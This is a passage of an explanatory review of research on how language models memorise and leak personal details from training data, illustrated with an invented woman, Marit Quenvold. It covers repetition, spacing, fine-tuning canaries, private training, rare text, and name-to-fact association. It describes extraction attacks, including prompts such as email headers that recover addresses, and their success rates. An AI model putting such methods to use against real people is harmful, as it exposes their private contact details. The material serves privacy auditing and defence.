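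Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies, with a different wording for each copy. For the best-informed attacker, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% with exact copies to 89% with reworded ones. For the attacker with only a name, accuracy was higher than with exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. The smaller model did not produce the facts when it had to write them out. Marit Quenvold may therefore be easier to look up by name if many websites describe her in different words than if they all copy one paragraph. Deduplication also leaves those differently worded descriptions in place.

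### Dilution and forgetting

On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of copies. Sixteen copies are about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and about 31 billion apart in the larger one, so the model has more time to forget each copy before the next one appears.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) also argues that the interval between repeats, counted in tokens, determines whether repetition helps a model learn or makes it overfit. The paper measures what a model retains about a text by the drop in loss

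$$\Delta(\tau) = \ell(\theta_t) - \ell(\theta_{t+\tau}).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_t)$ is the loss when the model first sees the text, and $\ell(\theta_{t+\tau})$ is the loss after $\tau$ further tokens of other text. If the loss on Marit Quenvold's page is 60 bits at first and 52 bits a billion tokens later, the drop is 8 bits. Part of this drop may come from general progress, since a model that has become better at English predicts every page better. To correct for this, one would have to subtract the drop for similar pages that the model has never seen.

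A toy calculation shows how much spacing could matter. Suppose that each copy leaves a trace of strength 1, and that the trace shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) over every 5 billion tokens of other text. This rate is invented. If $k$ copies stand at equal distances in a corpus of $N$ billion tokens, with the last one at the end, the traces left after training add up to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e^{-jN/(5k)} \approx \frac{1}{1-e^{-N/(5k)}}.$$

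For 64 copies, the total is 3.7 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 1.3 in a corpus of 500 billion, which would need 320 copies to reach 3.7. In this calculation, the total depends only on the ratio of copies to tokens. Wei and colleagues likewise conclude that the risk depends on how frequent the sensitive text is relative to the size of the corpus. For a single copy at a random position, a larger corpus helps because the copy is less likely to come near the end. The chance that it falls in the last 5 billion tokens is 5% in the smaller corpus and 1% in the larger one.

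Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing with six more 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that was given them throughout training. The copies were four times as dense as usual in both cases, which may have increased memorisation in the last quarter but did not prevent forgetting after the first. In snapshots taken during training, memorisation rose as long as the copies kept coming, peaked when they stopped, and then declined, even for texts with 256 copies.

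Forgetting can also be slow. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares Comma, an open model trained on 2 trillion tokens, with DFM Decoder, a version of Comma that other developers trained on 30 billion more tokens, partly in Danish. When the models were prompted with the openings of documents from Comma's training text, 13.6% of Comma's outputs and 11.4% of DFM Decoder's contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from that text.

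The two results are compatible. The extra training was only 1.5% as long as the original, and a third of its text came from the original collection, so the model still saw some of the old material. The Hubble run, by contrast, used 25 billion tokens that contained the copies, followed by 75 billion that contained none.

A developer could therefore lower the risk by placing text with personal details early in training. This does not help with fine-tuning data, which always come last.

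### Repetition in fine-tuning

Noor, Lyu and Jiang, in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many copies it takes for an email address or phone number to leak from fine-tuning data. They added 800 canaries to 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and listing the personal details in a text. Each canary was a passage that stopped just before an email address or phone number, which the model had to learn to supply.

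The canaries occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. Training made three passes, so the exposure counts are three times these numbers. Noor and colleagues then gave each model the passages and checked whether its output contained the right answer. The table shows the average over three training runs.

| Copies | Exposure count | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
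| 1 | 3 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 30 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 60 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 150 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

In each model, the leakage rate stays near zero and then rises steeply, but the rise comes much later in Gemma-3 and VaultGemma than in LLaMA and Gemma-2. At ten copies, LLaMA and Gemma-2 leaked most of the canaries, while Gemma-3 leaked almost none. VaultGemma leaked nearly half of the most frequent canaries despite its private pretraining. Its privacy guarantee covers only the pretraining text, not anything a customer adds later.

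Each row of the table uses different canaries, and some could have been easier to extract than others. Noor and colleagues therefore trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 canaries, repeated different numbers of times. The extraction rate rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty, so the repetition itself caused the increase.

The differences between models are less stable than they appear in the table. In a second set of runs, the researchers chose each model's training settings by how well it did its tasks. Gemma-3-1B leaked 29.8% of the canaries with a single copy, though this varied widely from run to run, and 93.6% of those with ten. VaultGemma leaked 4.4% of those with a single copy and 95.8% of those with ten. From the first set of runs alone, ten copies might have seemed safe for both models.

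It was also hard to predict which canaries would leak. Noor and colleagues found that the exposure score separated leaked canaries from the rest with an AUC of 0.69. A membership inference method that could tell training examples from new ones almost perfectly in some of the runs had an AUC of 0.54 on this task, barely better than chance.

### Private training beyond its guarantee

Noor and colleagues also tested private training, first with only its limit on how much each example can change the weights, then with the noise added. With only the limit, LLaMA's extraction rate at ten copies fell from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at fifty copies it was still 100%. Gemma-3-1B's rate at fifty copies rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

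With the noise added, at $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts on the four models succeeded. Extraction also failed when the researchers sampled ten answers for each canary, and when they relaxed the privacy setting to $\varepsilon = 8$.

The theory guarantees far less. If each example counts as one record, the group-privacy bound for fifty copies multiplies the baseline probability of a correct guess by $e^{250}$, or about $10^{108}$, so it guarantees nothing for any real address. The $\delta$ term makes the bound useless at far fewer copies. By the formula for $\delta_k$, this term alone adds 0.0015 for two copies, 0.22 for three and more than 1 for four, however hard the secret is to guess. Of the six counts in the experiment, the guarantee is useful only for one and two copies.

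The bound is much more pessimistic because it must hold for the worst possible data and for an attacker who can inspect every weight, whereas the attacker in this experiment could only read the model's output. The experiment also can't rule out occasional leaks. Only 960 of the 9,600 attempts concerned canaries with fifty copies, and even if those attempts were fully independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

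Poor learning is probably not the only reason the private models leaked nothing. LLaMA's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% under private training, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would achieve. But in the runs with separately chosen settings, private training lowered Gemma-3-1B's accuracy only from 81% to 72%, and the model still leaked none of the canaries with one, ten or fifty copies. The ordinary version leaked nearly all of those with ten.

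### When frequency predicts little

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, call frequency a poor predictor of memorisation. They studied personal details that a model reads but never has to produce. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and other models on German hospital discharge letters to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the letter. The letters contained names, but the plans used as answers had blanks where the names would be.

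For the attack, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from a letter and the first character of the name that came next. How often a name occurred in the letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

That figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, so the relationship is stronger than it sounds. The figure also comes from fitting a straight line. If the rate stays near zero and then rises sharply, as it did for the canaries, a straight line fits badly even when frequency matters a great deal.

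The larger problem is that the count includes guesses. A name counted as extracted if it occurred anywhere in the letters, even when it was the wrong name for that passage. By this measure, the fine-tuned model in the comparison produced 2,088 different names, while the original Llama, which was not fine-tuned on the letters, produced 3,974. When only the correct name counted, the fine-tuned model had 29 hits and the original 25. The fine-tuned model therefore showed hardly any memorisation that frequency could predict.

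Their observation about some of the most frequent names is harder to dismiss. These names stood in the headers of the letters, and the models memorised them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. The task, the loss or the names' position in the document could explain this.

Szep and colleagues favour the task as the explanation. A name in a header doesn't help the model write a follow-up plan, whereas in the canary experiment the address was the required answer, so every copy trained the model to produce the address that the attacker later tried to extract. But when they compared their three datasets, they found that the type of task had no direct effect on leakage. The model that leaked the most names had been trained to sort financial documents, which doesn't require writing names.

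Which part of the text the loss covers could matter even more. Many developers compute the loss only on the answer, which doesn't train the model to predict a name in the input, however often the name occurs. Szep and colleagues do not report which method they used, but their results suggest that the loss covered the letters too. Fine-tuning made the model much more confident about the names in the letters, and a higher learning rate taught it the contents of the headers, which it should not have learned if the loss had ignored them.

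Position is a plausible explanation of the result for patients' names. A header comes at the start of a letter, after a few words that are the same in thousands of other letters, so a left-to-right model has almost no context for telling one patient from another. Position doesn't explain the result for the senior doctors, whose names follow the same words every time and should be easy to learn. Szep and colleagues also say they removed common headers while cleaning the data, so the model may have seen some of these names less often than the counts imply.

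The evidence suggests that the loss is not the main cause, but it cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the position. A cleaner experiment would put canaries at random places in the letters, a random number of times, and train one model with the loss on the whole text and another with the loss on the answers only. Until then, the study is a good reason not to assume that results for required answers also hold for names in the background, but only weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter.

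### No safe number of mentions

A rule such as "fewer than ten mentions is safe" would have to specify the model and how its developers trained it. In Gemma-3-1B, ten copies gave an extraction rate of 1% with one set of training settings, 94% with another, and zero with private training. In pretraining, the effect of ten copies would also depend on the amount of other text and how much of it came after them.

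The threshold also depends on what counts as a leak. Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. With four copies of a passage, the model's loss already showed that it had memorised the text, but a test of whether it could reproduce the passage word for word detected nothing until there were 16 copies. Low average rates at low exposure counts can also hide the unusual texts that a model memorises after very few exposures.

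Marit Quenvold can search the web and count the pages that mention her, but she cannot find out how many of them a developer kept, how many passes training made over the data, or whether her pages came early or late in training. The developer knows these things and can also insert canaries (made-up secrets) into the same training run, repeating some more often than others, to see where leakage begins. The result would apply to that model, and to secrets and prompts like the ones tested.

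## Why unusual text can be memorised after very few exposures

How much a model memorises depends on how much each exposure changes it, as well as on the number of exposures. Training changes the weights most where the model predicted badly, and a model predicts unusual text badly. A single page about Marit Quenvold might therefore change the weights more than another copy of a software licence that the model can already reproduce.

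### What surprise does to an update

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of about 13 bits. The update grows by a smaller factor than the loss, because training raises the right token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which cannot exceed 1.

| Probability of the right token | Loss in bits | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
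| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.9999 |

So a very surprising token gets only about twice the push of one the model gave a 50% probability, but many times the push of one it already expected. In a familiar licence, nearly every token has a probability close to 1 and gets almost no push, while the first piece of "Quenvold" gets nearly the full push.

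A text that produces a large gradient may still change the model little. Training averages the gradients of all the texts in a batch, so the gradient from one page among a thousand is divided by a thousand. Adam, the method most developers use to turn gradients into updates, then divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a large gradient has a large effect only if it is large compared with that weight's recent gradients. Training on later text then changes the same weights again.

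Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of an update on a given text into three factors:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, \cos(\Phi, u).$$

Here $u$ is the change that training subtracts from the weights, and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the text's loss, averaged over the step. The first factor is how sensitive the text's loss is to changes in the weights, and the second is the size of the update. The cosine measures how well the update's direction lowers the text's loss. At 0 the loss doesn't change, and below 0 the model gets worse at predicting the text.

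They applied this mainly to Pythia-1B. They grouped passages by whether the finished model could continue them word for word, and by whether the training text contained at most five copies or more. Among the rare passages, the memorised ones stood out by the direction of their updates, not the size. The cosine between a passage's gradient and its own update was about 0.25 for the memorised passages and 0.18 for the others.

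Updates from other text kept damaging the model's memory of the frequent passages, so those passages needed repetition to stay memorised. On average, the same updates hardly affected its memory of the rare passages. A memory formed from very few exposures can therefore last if it happens to be stored where other text does not disturb it.

This doesn't show how often that happens, because Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model still had memorised. They also used only 32 passages per group, and they simulated the updates from saved copies of the model without the full optimiser state.

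### Rare words in a small, full model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that rare words are associated with stronger memorisation. It measures memorisation in bits, by comparing the model being tested with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 300 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs 200, the tested model has memorised 100 bits of it.

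They gave each training text a score for the rarity of its words:

$$\text{rarity}(d) = \frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{w \in d} \log \frac{|D|}{\text{count}(w)},$$

where $|d|$ is the length of the text, $|D|$ is the number of texts, and count$(w)$ is how often the word occurs in all of them. In a model with 20 million parameters, and among texts with any measurable memorisation, those with rarer words were more strongly memorised. Of the twenty most memorised texts, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The text with the highest rarity score, a Japanese passage, had the third-highest memorisation, and the model could regenerate all of it from a single token. That token presumably occurred in hardly any other passage, so it was enough to identify this one.

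The model saw the Japanese passage thousands of times, although it was one of about 260,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues describe their experiments on text as a repeat of earlier ones that ran for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step. With those settings, training made roughly 8,000 passes over the 260,000 sequences, or about 31,000 passes if there were 65,536 sequences, the number given in the paper's captions.

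The model was also tiny. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives this one a capacity of 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. They trained it on more text than it could memorise, but it still had about 4 bits of capacity per training token. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 0.002 bits per token. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about what a large model memorises after one exposure than about which texts a small model memorises when it is trained on all of them thousands of times.

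Part of the correlation is also built into the measure. If the reference model can encode a standard notice in 50 bits, no model can memorise more than 50 bits of it. A passage that takes the reference model 600 bits to encode leaves far more to memorise.

### Two early extractions

Two older demonstrations also involved more exposures than a count of documents suggests. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" once to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to predict the text character by character, and stopped before it began to overfit. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the network supplied the rest. (People sometimes remember this secret as a credit card number, but the credit card numbers in the paper came from a different model, trained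 on the Enron emails.)

The model was probably trained on the inserted sentence several times, even though it appeared only once in the data, because training a model like this until it stops improving normally takes several passes. The words "My social security number is" also rarely appear in financial news, so there was almost no other text from which the network could learn a competing continuation.

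In a further experiment, two versions of a word-level model reached almost the same accuracy with different training settings. Nine insertions of a random phrase were enough to make it extractable from one version, while the other memorised far less. Surprise was the same in both cases, so it can't alone determine how much a model memorises.

In the second demonstration, an attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues got the model to write a real person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, report that an internet search found these details on only six pages. That search covered the web rather than GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI had collected by following links from Reddit. Because GPT-2 made 12 passes over its training text, it would have seen the details about 12 times if the text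 included one such page, and about 72 times if it included all six.

Wallace and colleagues describe an even rarer case, in which GPT-2 invented a chat between two real users whose usernames appear only twice on the web, both times in leaked chat logs. GPT-2 also wrote a news story about a real murder that named the victim of a different murder as the killer, so a model can memorise a rare name and still get the facts wrong.

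These cases came from a search for unusual text. Out of 600,000 generated samples, the researchers picked 1,800 candidates, mostly because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than a comparison measure, such as a smaller model's probability or the text's compressed size, would suggest. Of these, 604 contained text from the training data, and 46 of those named people who were not in the news. The search proves that GPT-2 had memorised rare details about some people. Because the filter favoured unusual text, the search can't show that GPT-2 memorised such text more readily than ordinary text.

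### Text shown only once

Pretraining often makes only one pass over the data, so a model may see a passage only once. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tested what Pythia-1B and Amber-7B retained of complex passages that appeared once in their training data. They called a passage complex if a compression program shrank it by less than 20%, and they counted it as appearing once if no other training text shared a run of 30 tokens with it. They gave the model 32 tokens of the passage and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its output into the real next 64 tokens.

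The models never memorised most of these passages. But for some, the number of errors rose and fell during training without any overall trend, so a passage could seem forgotten and later reappear without further training on it. Duan and colleagues call these memories latent. They picked passages that a model got almost entirely wrong at one point (more than 50 errors) but nearly right within the next 10,000 steps (fewer than 10). They then made 200 copies of the earlier model, each with a little random noise added to its weights, and some of these copies produced the passages. Adding noise did not recover passages that were absent from the model's training or that it had been trained on but had not memorised. Sampling 200 answers from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the latent passages either.

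The latent memorised passages had a much lower loss than the rest, so computing the loss is a simpler way to find them than adding noise.

Whether these memories came from one exposure is less clear. One printed example is a Spanish message that a chat bot sends to people who ask for help in the wrong channel. The model's attempts to reproduce it include an instruction that is missing from the target passage, which suggests that the model had learned from other versions of the message. Another example is a website disclaimer. The noise experiment shows that the information was in the weights, but not which texts it came from.

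Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that memorisation of a whole passage after one exposure is probably an illusion. They examined the rarest passages that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording. A further 17% followed a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common patterns. In some cases, an earlier version of the model could write the passage before being trained on it.

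They also tested single exposures by putting new passages into one batch for partly trained Pythia models, then continuing with ordinary training text. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of a normal passage, and some of those may have been guesses. Larger batches reduced this number, and Pythia's real pretraining used 1,024 sequences per batch. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens, the model reproduced only about 5.

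A limit of 12 tokens is less reassuring for personal details than for long passages, because a phone number or an email address can fit within it. But digits and usernames are more like the shuffled text than the normal text, and the model managed only about 5 tokens of shuffled text.

### Why a strong trace can be hard to read out

Huang and colleagues repeated both normal and shuffled passages 20 to 40 times. In all but one comparison, the models reproduced longer stretches of the normal passages, even though the loss fell faster on the shuffled passages that they memorised. This suggests that surprise is not all that matters, because shuffled text is about as surprising as text can be.

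Training can improve a model's predictions more on strange text than on ordinary text and still leave the strange text less likely to be reproduced. For example, if training lowers the loss on a strange token from 13 bits to 3, and on an ordinary token from 2 bits to 0.5, the model gains 10 bits on the strange token and only 1.5 on the ordinary one. But the strange token then has a probability of 0.125, while the ordinary one has a probability of 0.71. If someone samples ten such tokens in a row, the ordinary text comes out right about 3% of the time, and the strange text about once in a billion attempts.

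Unusual text can be easier to detect by membership inference but harder to extract. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Morris and colleagues measured gains in bits and found more memorisation in texts with rare words. Duan and colleagues measured whether models reproduced text, and found that they needed fewer repeats to memorise simple, compressible strings than complex ones.

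*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that redundancy, the extent to which a text repeats the same tokens, is a deeper cause of memorisation than frequency. In tests of Pythia models on about 10,000 passages, about 79% of the memorised passages had low redundancy. That figure alone doesn't show that low redundancy makes memorisation more likely, because low-redundancy passages might be just as common among those the models did not memorise. The paper's abstract suggests the opposite, concluding that more redundant content is "more memorable".

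The study's case against frequency has a similar weakness. The researchers divided the passages into memorised and non-memorised groups and found that frequency made little difference to scores within the memorised group. But if frequency mainly determines which group a passage falls into, its effect will look small within that group. The study found a correlation with redundancy, but it did not show that redundancy predicts memorisation better than frequency does.

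### What one document adds

A better way to isolate the effect of one unusual document is to train models with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a document's counterfactual memorisation as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \text{ not in training}].$$

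Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Guesses cancel out in the subtraction.

Retraining a model without each document in turn would take too much computation. Instead, for each collection of about two million documents, researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training text of about 100 models and missing from about 300. One announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. A news report about a specific event scored 0.28, and a formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.04. Tables, lists and text in several languages also tended to score high.

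Scores peaked at intermediate difficulty, however, rather than among the most unusual documents. The hardest documents, many of them garbled or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them could not learn them. These models made 60 passes over their data, so this is again evidence about single documents that were repeated many times in training.

Documents with many near-copies also scored low, which follows from the definition. If ten pages give the same address and one is removed, the model still learns it from the other nine. So a low score for one page about Marit Quenvold would not show that the model has memorised little about her.

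The definition comes from Vitaly Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which explains why memorising single examples can be useful. Feldman considers classification tasks in which many cases belong to rare types, the "long tail" of the data. Suppose there are a million training examples, and a fifth of all cases belong to types that each make up one case in a million. By chance, about 37% of these types will occur exactly once in the training data. A learner that ignores types it saw only once will be unprepared for 37% of that fifth, or about 7% of new cases.

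A learning algorithm can't distinguish single examples of a type that will return from useless oddities, so to do well on the first kind it has to memorise some of the second. For a language model, one page in an unfamiliar dialect may help with predicting other pages in that dialect. Marit Quenvold's email address helps only if it turns up again, but the training procedure doesn't mark it as useless.

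### When surprise outweighs rarity

Unusual text can leave a larger trace per exposure than ordinary text, but a rare name has few exposures in a whole corpus, and long stretches of other text separate or follow them. The toy calculation for the Hubble models, in which a trace shrinks by a factor of $e$ over every 5 billion tokens, illustrates the balance between these effects. Suppose an unusual page leaves a trace of 2 and each copy of an ordinary page leaves a trace of 1. If the unusual page occurs once at a random point in 100 billion tokens, its average trace at the end is 0.1, compared with 3.7 for 64 evenly spaced copies of the ordinary page. If it occurs within the last billion tokens, its trace is at least 1.6. If its trace doesn't fade at all, as with the longest-lasting of the rare passages in Eichin and colleagues' study, it is 2 wherever the page occurred.

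Rarity should therefore outweigh surprise in pretraining that makes one pass over trillions of tokens in big batches, at least when an attacker is trying to extract a private person's details. Surprise becomes more important when training makes many passes over a small collection, or when the unusual text comes near the end. Both often happen in fine-tuning, so a hospital or company that fine-tunes a model on its own records has more reason to worry about its rarest records than the original model's developer does. Surprise also matters more when the attacker can measure the model's loss and only wants to know whether a text was in the training data.

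Which tokens are surprising also matters. The pieces of "Quenvold" produce a strong push, but only towards predicting her surname. The push that could lead the model to reveal her address comes later in the sentence, at "heron52".

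## How context ties a fact to a name

Training a model to predict "heron52" changes how it responds to all the preceding words. On Marit Quenvold's page, these are her name, "a native of Bodø" and "answers mail at". The model can produce the address from her name alone only if it relies mainly on the name rather than the whole sequence. Whether it does depends largely on the text in which the name and address appeared.

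### Counting the name, the fact and the pair

Suppose Marit Quenvold's name occurs 40 times in the training text. It appears once on a page with her hometown and address, 38 times in sailing results such as "Marit Quenvold, Nordvind", and once in a list of volunteers. Her address also appears, without her name, at the bottom of 24 notices from the harbour office.

| Fact | Occurrences of her name | Occurrences of the fact | Both together |
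|---|---|---|---|
| Her sailing club, Nordvind | 40 | 600 | 38 |
| Her hometown, Bodø | 40 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Her address, heron52@example.org | 40 | 25 | 1 |

Only one of the 40 occurrences of her name can teach the model where she comes from. The others may make this harder to learn, because they train the model to continue her name with a sailing club. The 50,000 occurrences of Bodø make the town a more likely guess for any Norwegian, but all except one are about something else. The 24 notices train the model to write her address after the words of a notice. Someone who types the beginning of a notice might therefore get the address without learning whose it is.

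So the exposure count that matters for association is the count for the name and the fact together. With one pass over the data, her name has an exposure count of 40, but the pair of her name and her hometown has a count of 1.

Studies of general knowledge support this. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred in the same training sequence. It then tested whether a single linear formula could turn a model's internal vector for the first half into its vector for the second, for all facts of that type. Such a formula was more likely to exist when the pairs had occurred together more often on average, and very likely above a certain average, even early in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the probability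 of recalling a fact rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the fact's frequency.

### The Enron addresses

In 2022, Huang and colleagues ran the Enron experiment on three GPT-Neo models that are tiny by today's standards, so the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest. They left out the company's own addresses because most had the form firstname.lastname@enron.com, which a model could construct from the name. The table shows how many of the other 3,238 addresses each model got right.

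| What the prompt contained | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address | 29 | 98 | 177 |
| The 100 tokens before it | 28 | 148 | 246 |
| The 200 tokens before it | 36 | 179 | 285 |
| "the email address of", the name and "is" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The name and "[mailto:" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, below an "Original Message" line and after "From:" | 7 | 16 | 40 |
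| The name and the part of the address after the @ sign | 32 | 536 | 381 |

The two prompts with "[mailto:" contain the same name, but only the longer one recovered any addresses. This supports the view that the header worked by matching memorised text. Huang and colleagues also tried the longer prompt on an equal number of Enron addresses that were not in the training text. The model got 0.19% of these right, compared with 1.24% of those in the training text, so guessing would account for about six of the 40 correct answers.

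Many email addresses can be guessed from the owner's name and the domain, so the last row doesn't show a much bigger leak. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple rule that builds an address from the owner's name, usually from the first initial and the surname. Given the part after the @ sign, the rule got 510 addresses right without a language model. When they also supplied five other people's names and addresses from the same domain, the largest model got 1,200 right, while a rule that copied the most common pattern among the examples got 1,517.

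Only 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers had a username like heron52, which fits none of the 28 standard patterns. When the model was given the 200 tokens preceding the address, 42 of its 285 correct answers had such a username. These 42 are the experiment's best evidence of memory, although the preceding text could sometimes have contained an earlier copy of the address.

Repetition helped here too. The median address occurred 6 times in the Enron emails, while the median address recovered from 200 tokens occurred 30 times. But these figures count every occurrence of an address, with or without its owner's name.

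### Frequency and distance

In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied the pairs using the same GPT-Neo models and two larger ones, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. For comparison, they tested 31,161 general facts, such as that Lopburi is in Thailand.

They measured distance as the number of characters from the start of one item to the start of the other, and combined distance and frequency in an association easiness score:

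$$\text{AES}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, f_i(x,y).$$

Here $f_i(x,y)$ is how often $x$ and $y$ occur together at a distance in the $i$-th range, and $w_i$ is the weight of that range.

| Distance in characters | Weight |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | 1 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 |
| 21–50 | 0.25 |
| 51–100 | 0.125 |
| 101–200 | 0.05 |

In Marit Quenvold's sentence, "Bodø" starts 28 characters after the start of her name and the address starts 50 characters after it, so each pair scores 0.25. In the sailing results, "Nordvind" starts 16 characters after the start of her name, so each line scores 0.5. With 38 such lines, her club scores 38 × 0.5 = 19, 76 times the score of her hometown.

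Accuracy rose with the logarithm of this score, so each further gain required several times as many mentions. For general facts, it stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 1,000 appearances together. Accuracy was higher for pairs that appeared close together, though for email addresses this was clear only in the larger models.

Shao and colleagues also added up the separate occurrences of the two items. For general facts, this total predicted accuracy much less well than the score did. For the Enron addresses, it predicted accuracy about as well as the score, because an address there nearly always appears with its owner's name, which makes the counts hard to distinguish. So the evidence that joint occurrence matters more than the name's own frequency comes from general facts, not private details.

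The score also does not account for order, even though order matters in a left-to-right model. A town 28 characters before a name counts the same as one 28 characters after it.

At a score of about 10, the 6-billion-parameter model got over 30% of general facts right but under 5% of email addresses. Addresses are harder to get right, so this gap does not mean that models protect private details. An address has several tokens, all of which must be right, so a model that gets each of five tokens right 80% of the time gets the whole address right only 33% of the time. A general fact usually had a one-token answer, which counted if it appeared anywhere in the next ten tokens. Many general facts are also easy to guess, since a model that has learned what Thai place names look like can put Lopburi in Thailand. Shao and colleagues suggest that the messy style of emails also contributed.

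With the email header, the number of correct addresses rose to 68 of 3,294 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 109 (3.3%) for the 20-billion-parameter one. But when the prompt was only "the email address of [name] is", the largest model produced one correct address. Its best result for phone numbers was 25 correct of 3,101, with the prompt "call [name] at".

Forty of the 109 addresses followed that exact header and name somewhere in the training text. Shao and colleagues count the other 69 as association, though the model may have guessed some of them from the name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) also finds few correct answers of this kind and attributes most of them to cues in the prompt.

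### Continuing the original text

The Pythia models reproduced far more of their targets, from 2.7% for the smallest model to 13.6% for the largest, but Subramani and colleagues prompted them with up to 80 tokens of the original text. For email addresses, the rate rose from 2.3% to 19.6%, which a model with 2.8 billion parameters already reached. The largest model reproduced only 3–5% of phone numbers.

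Subramani and colleagues' measurements give little support for the statement in their summary that memorisation also rises with the amount of training. They scored how similar each output was to the target, and the largest model's average score hardly changed between 70,000 training steps and the final 143,000. Pythia models go through their training text only about once, so at 70,000 steps the model had not yet seen about half of it. If the score measured only memory, it should have risen after that point, unless most of the targets also occurred elsewhere in the text.

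One explanation is that the score gives credit for partial matches, which are easier to guess. For phone numbers without a country code, the largest model got the area code right 19.7% of the time but the whole number right 3.3% of the time. A city in the preceding text can reveal the area code. Subramani and colleagues did not run a control with addresses or numbers that were not in the training text, so even some of the exact matches could be guesses.

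A test like this measures extraction rather than association. The preceding text can include the owner's name, the employer and a familiar layout, and the model may need all of them to continue the sequence. The text may also include no name, as often happens with IP addresses. The 13.6% is therefore not the rate at which a stranger could look people up by name. It is more relevant to someone who has a copy of a document with the contact details blacked out.

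### Why different wordings help

A model can memorise a biography perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name once, followed by the date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained models on only these texts, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

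The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on the date of birth, which came directly after the name, and got 33% of those questions right. Even a larger model that had seen every biography 1,350 times did badly.

When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Different wording alone raised it to 41%, and reordering the same six sentences in five ways raised it to 70%.

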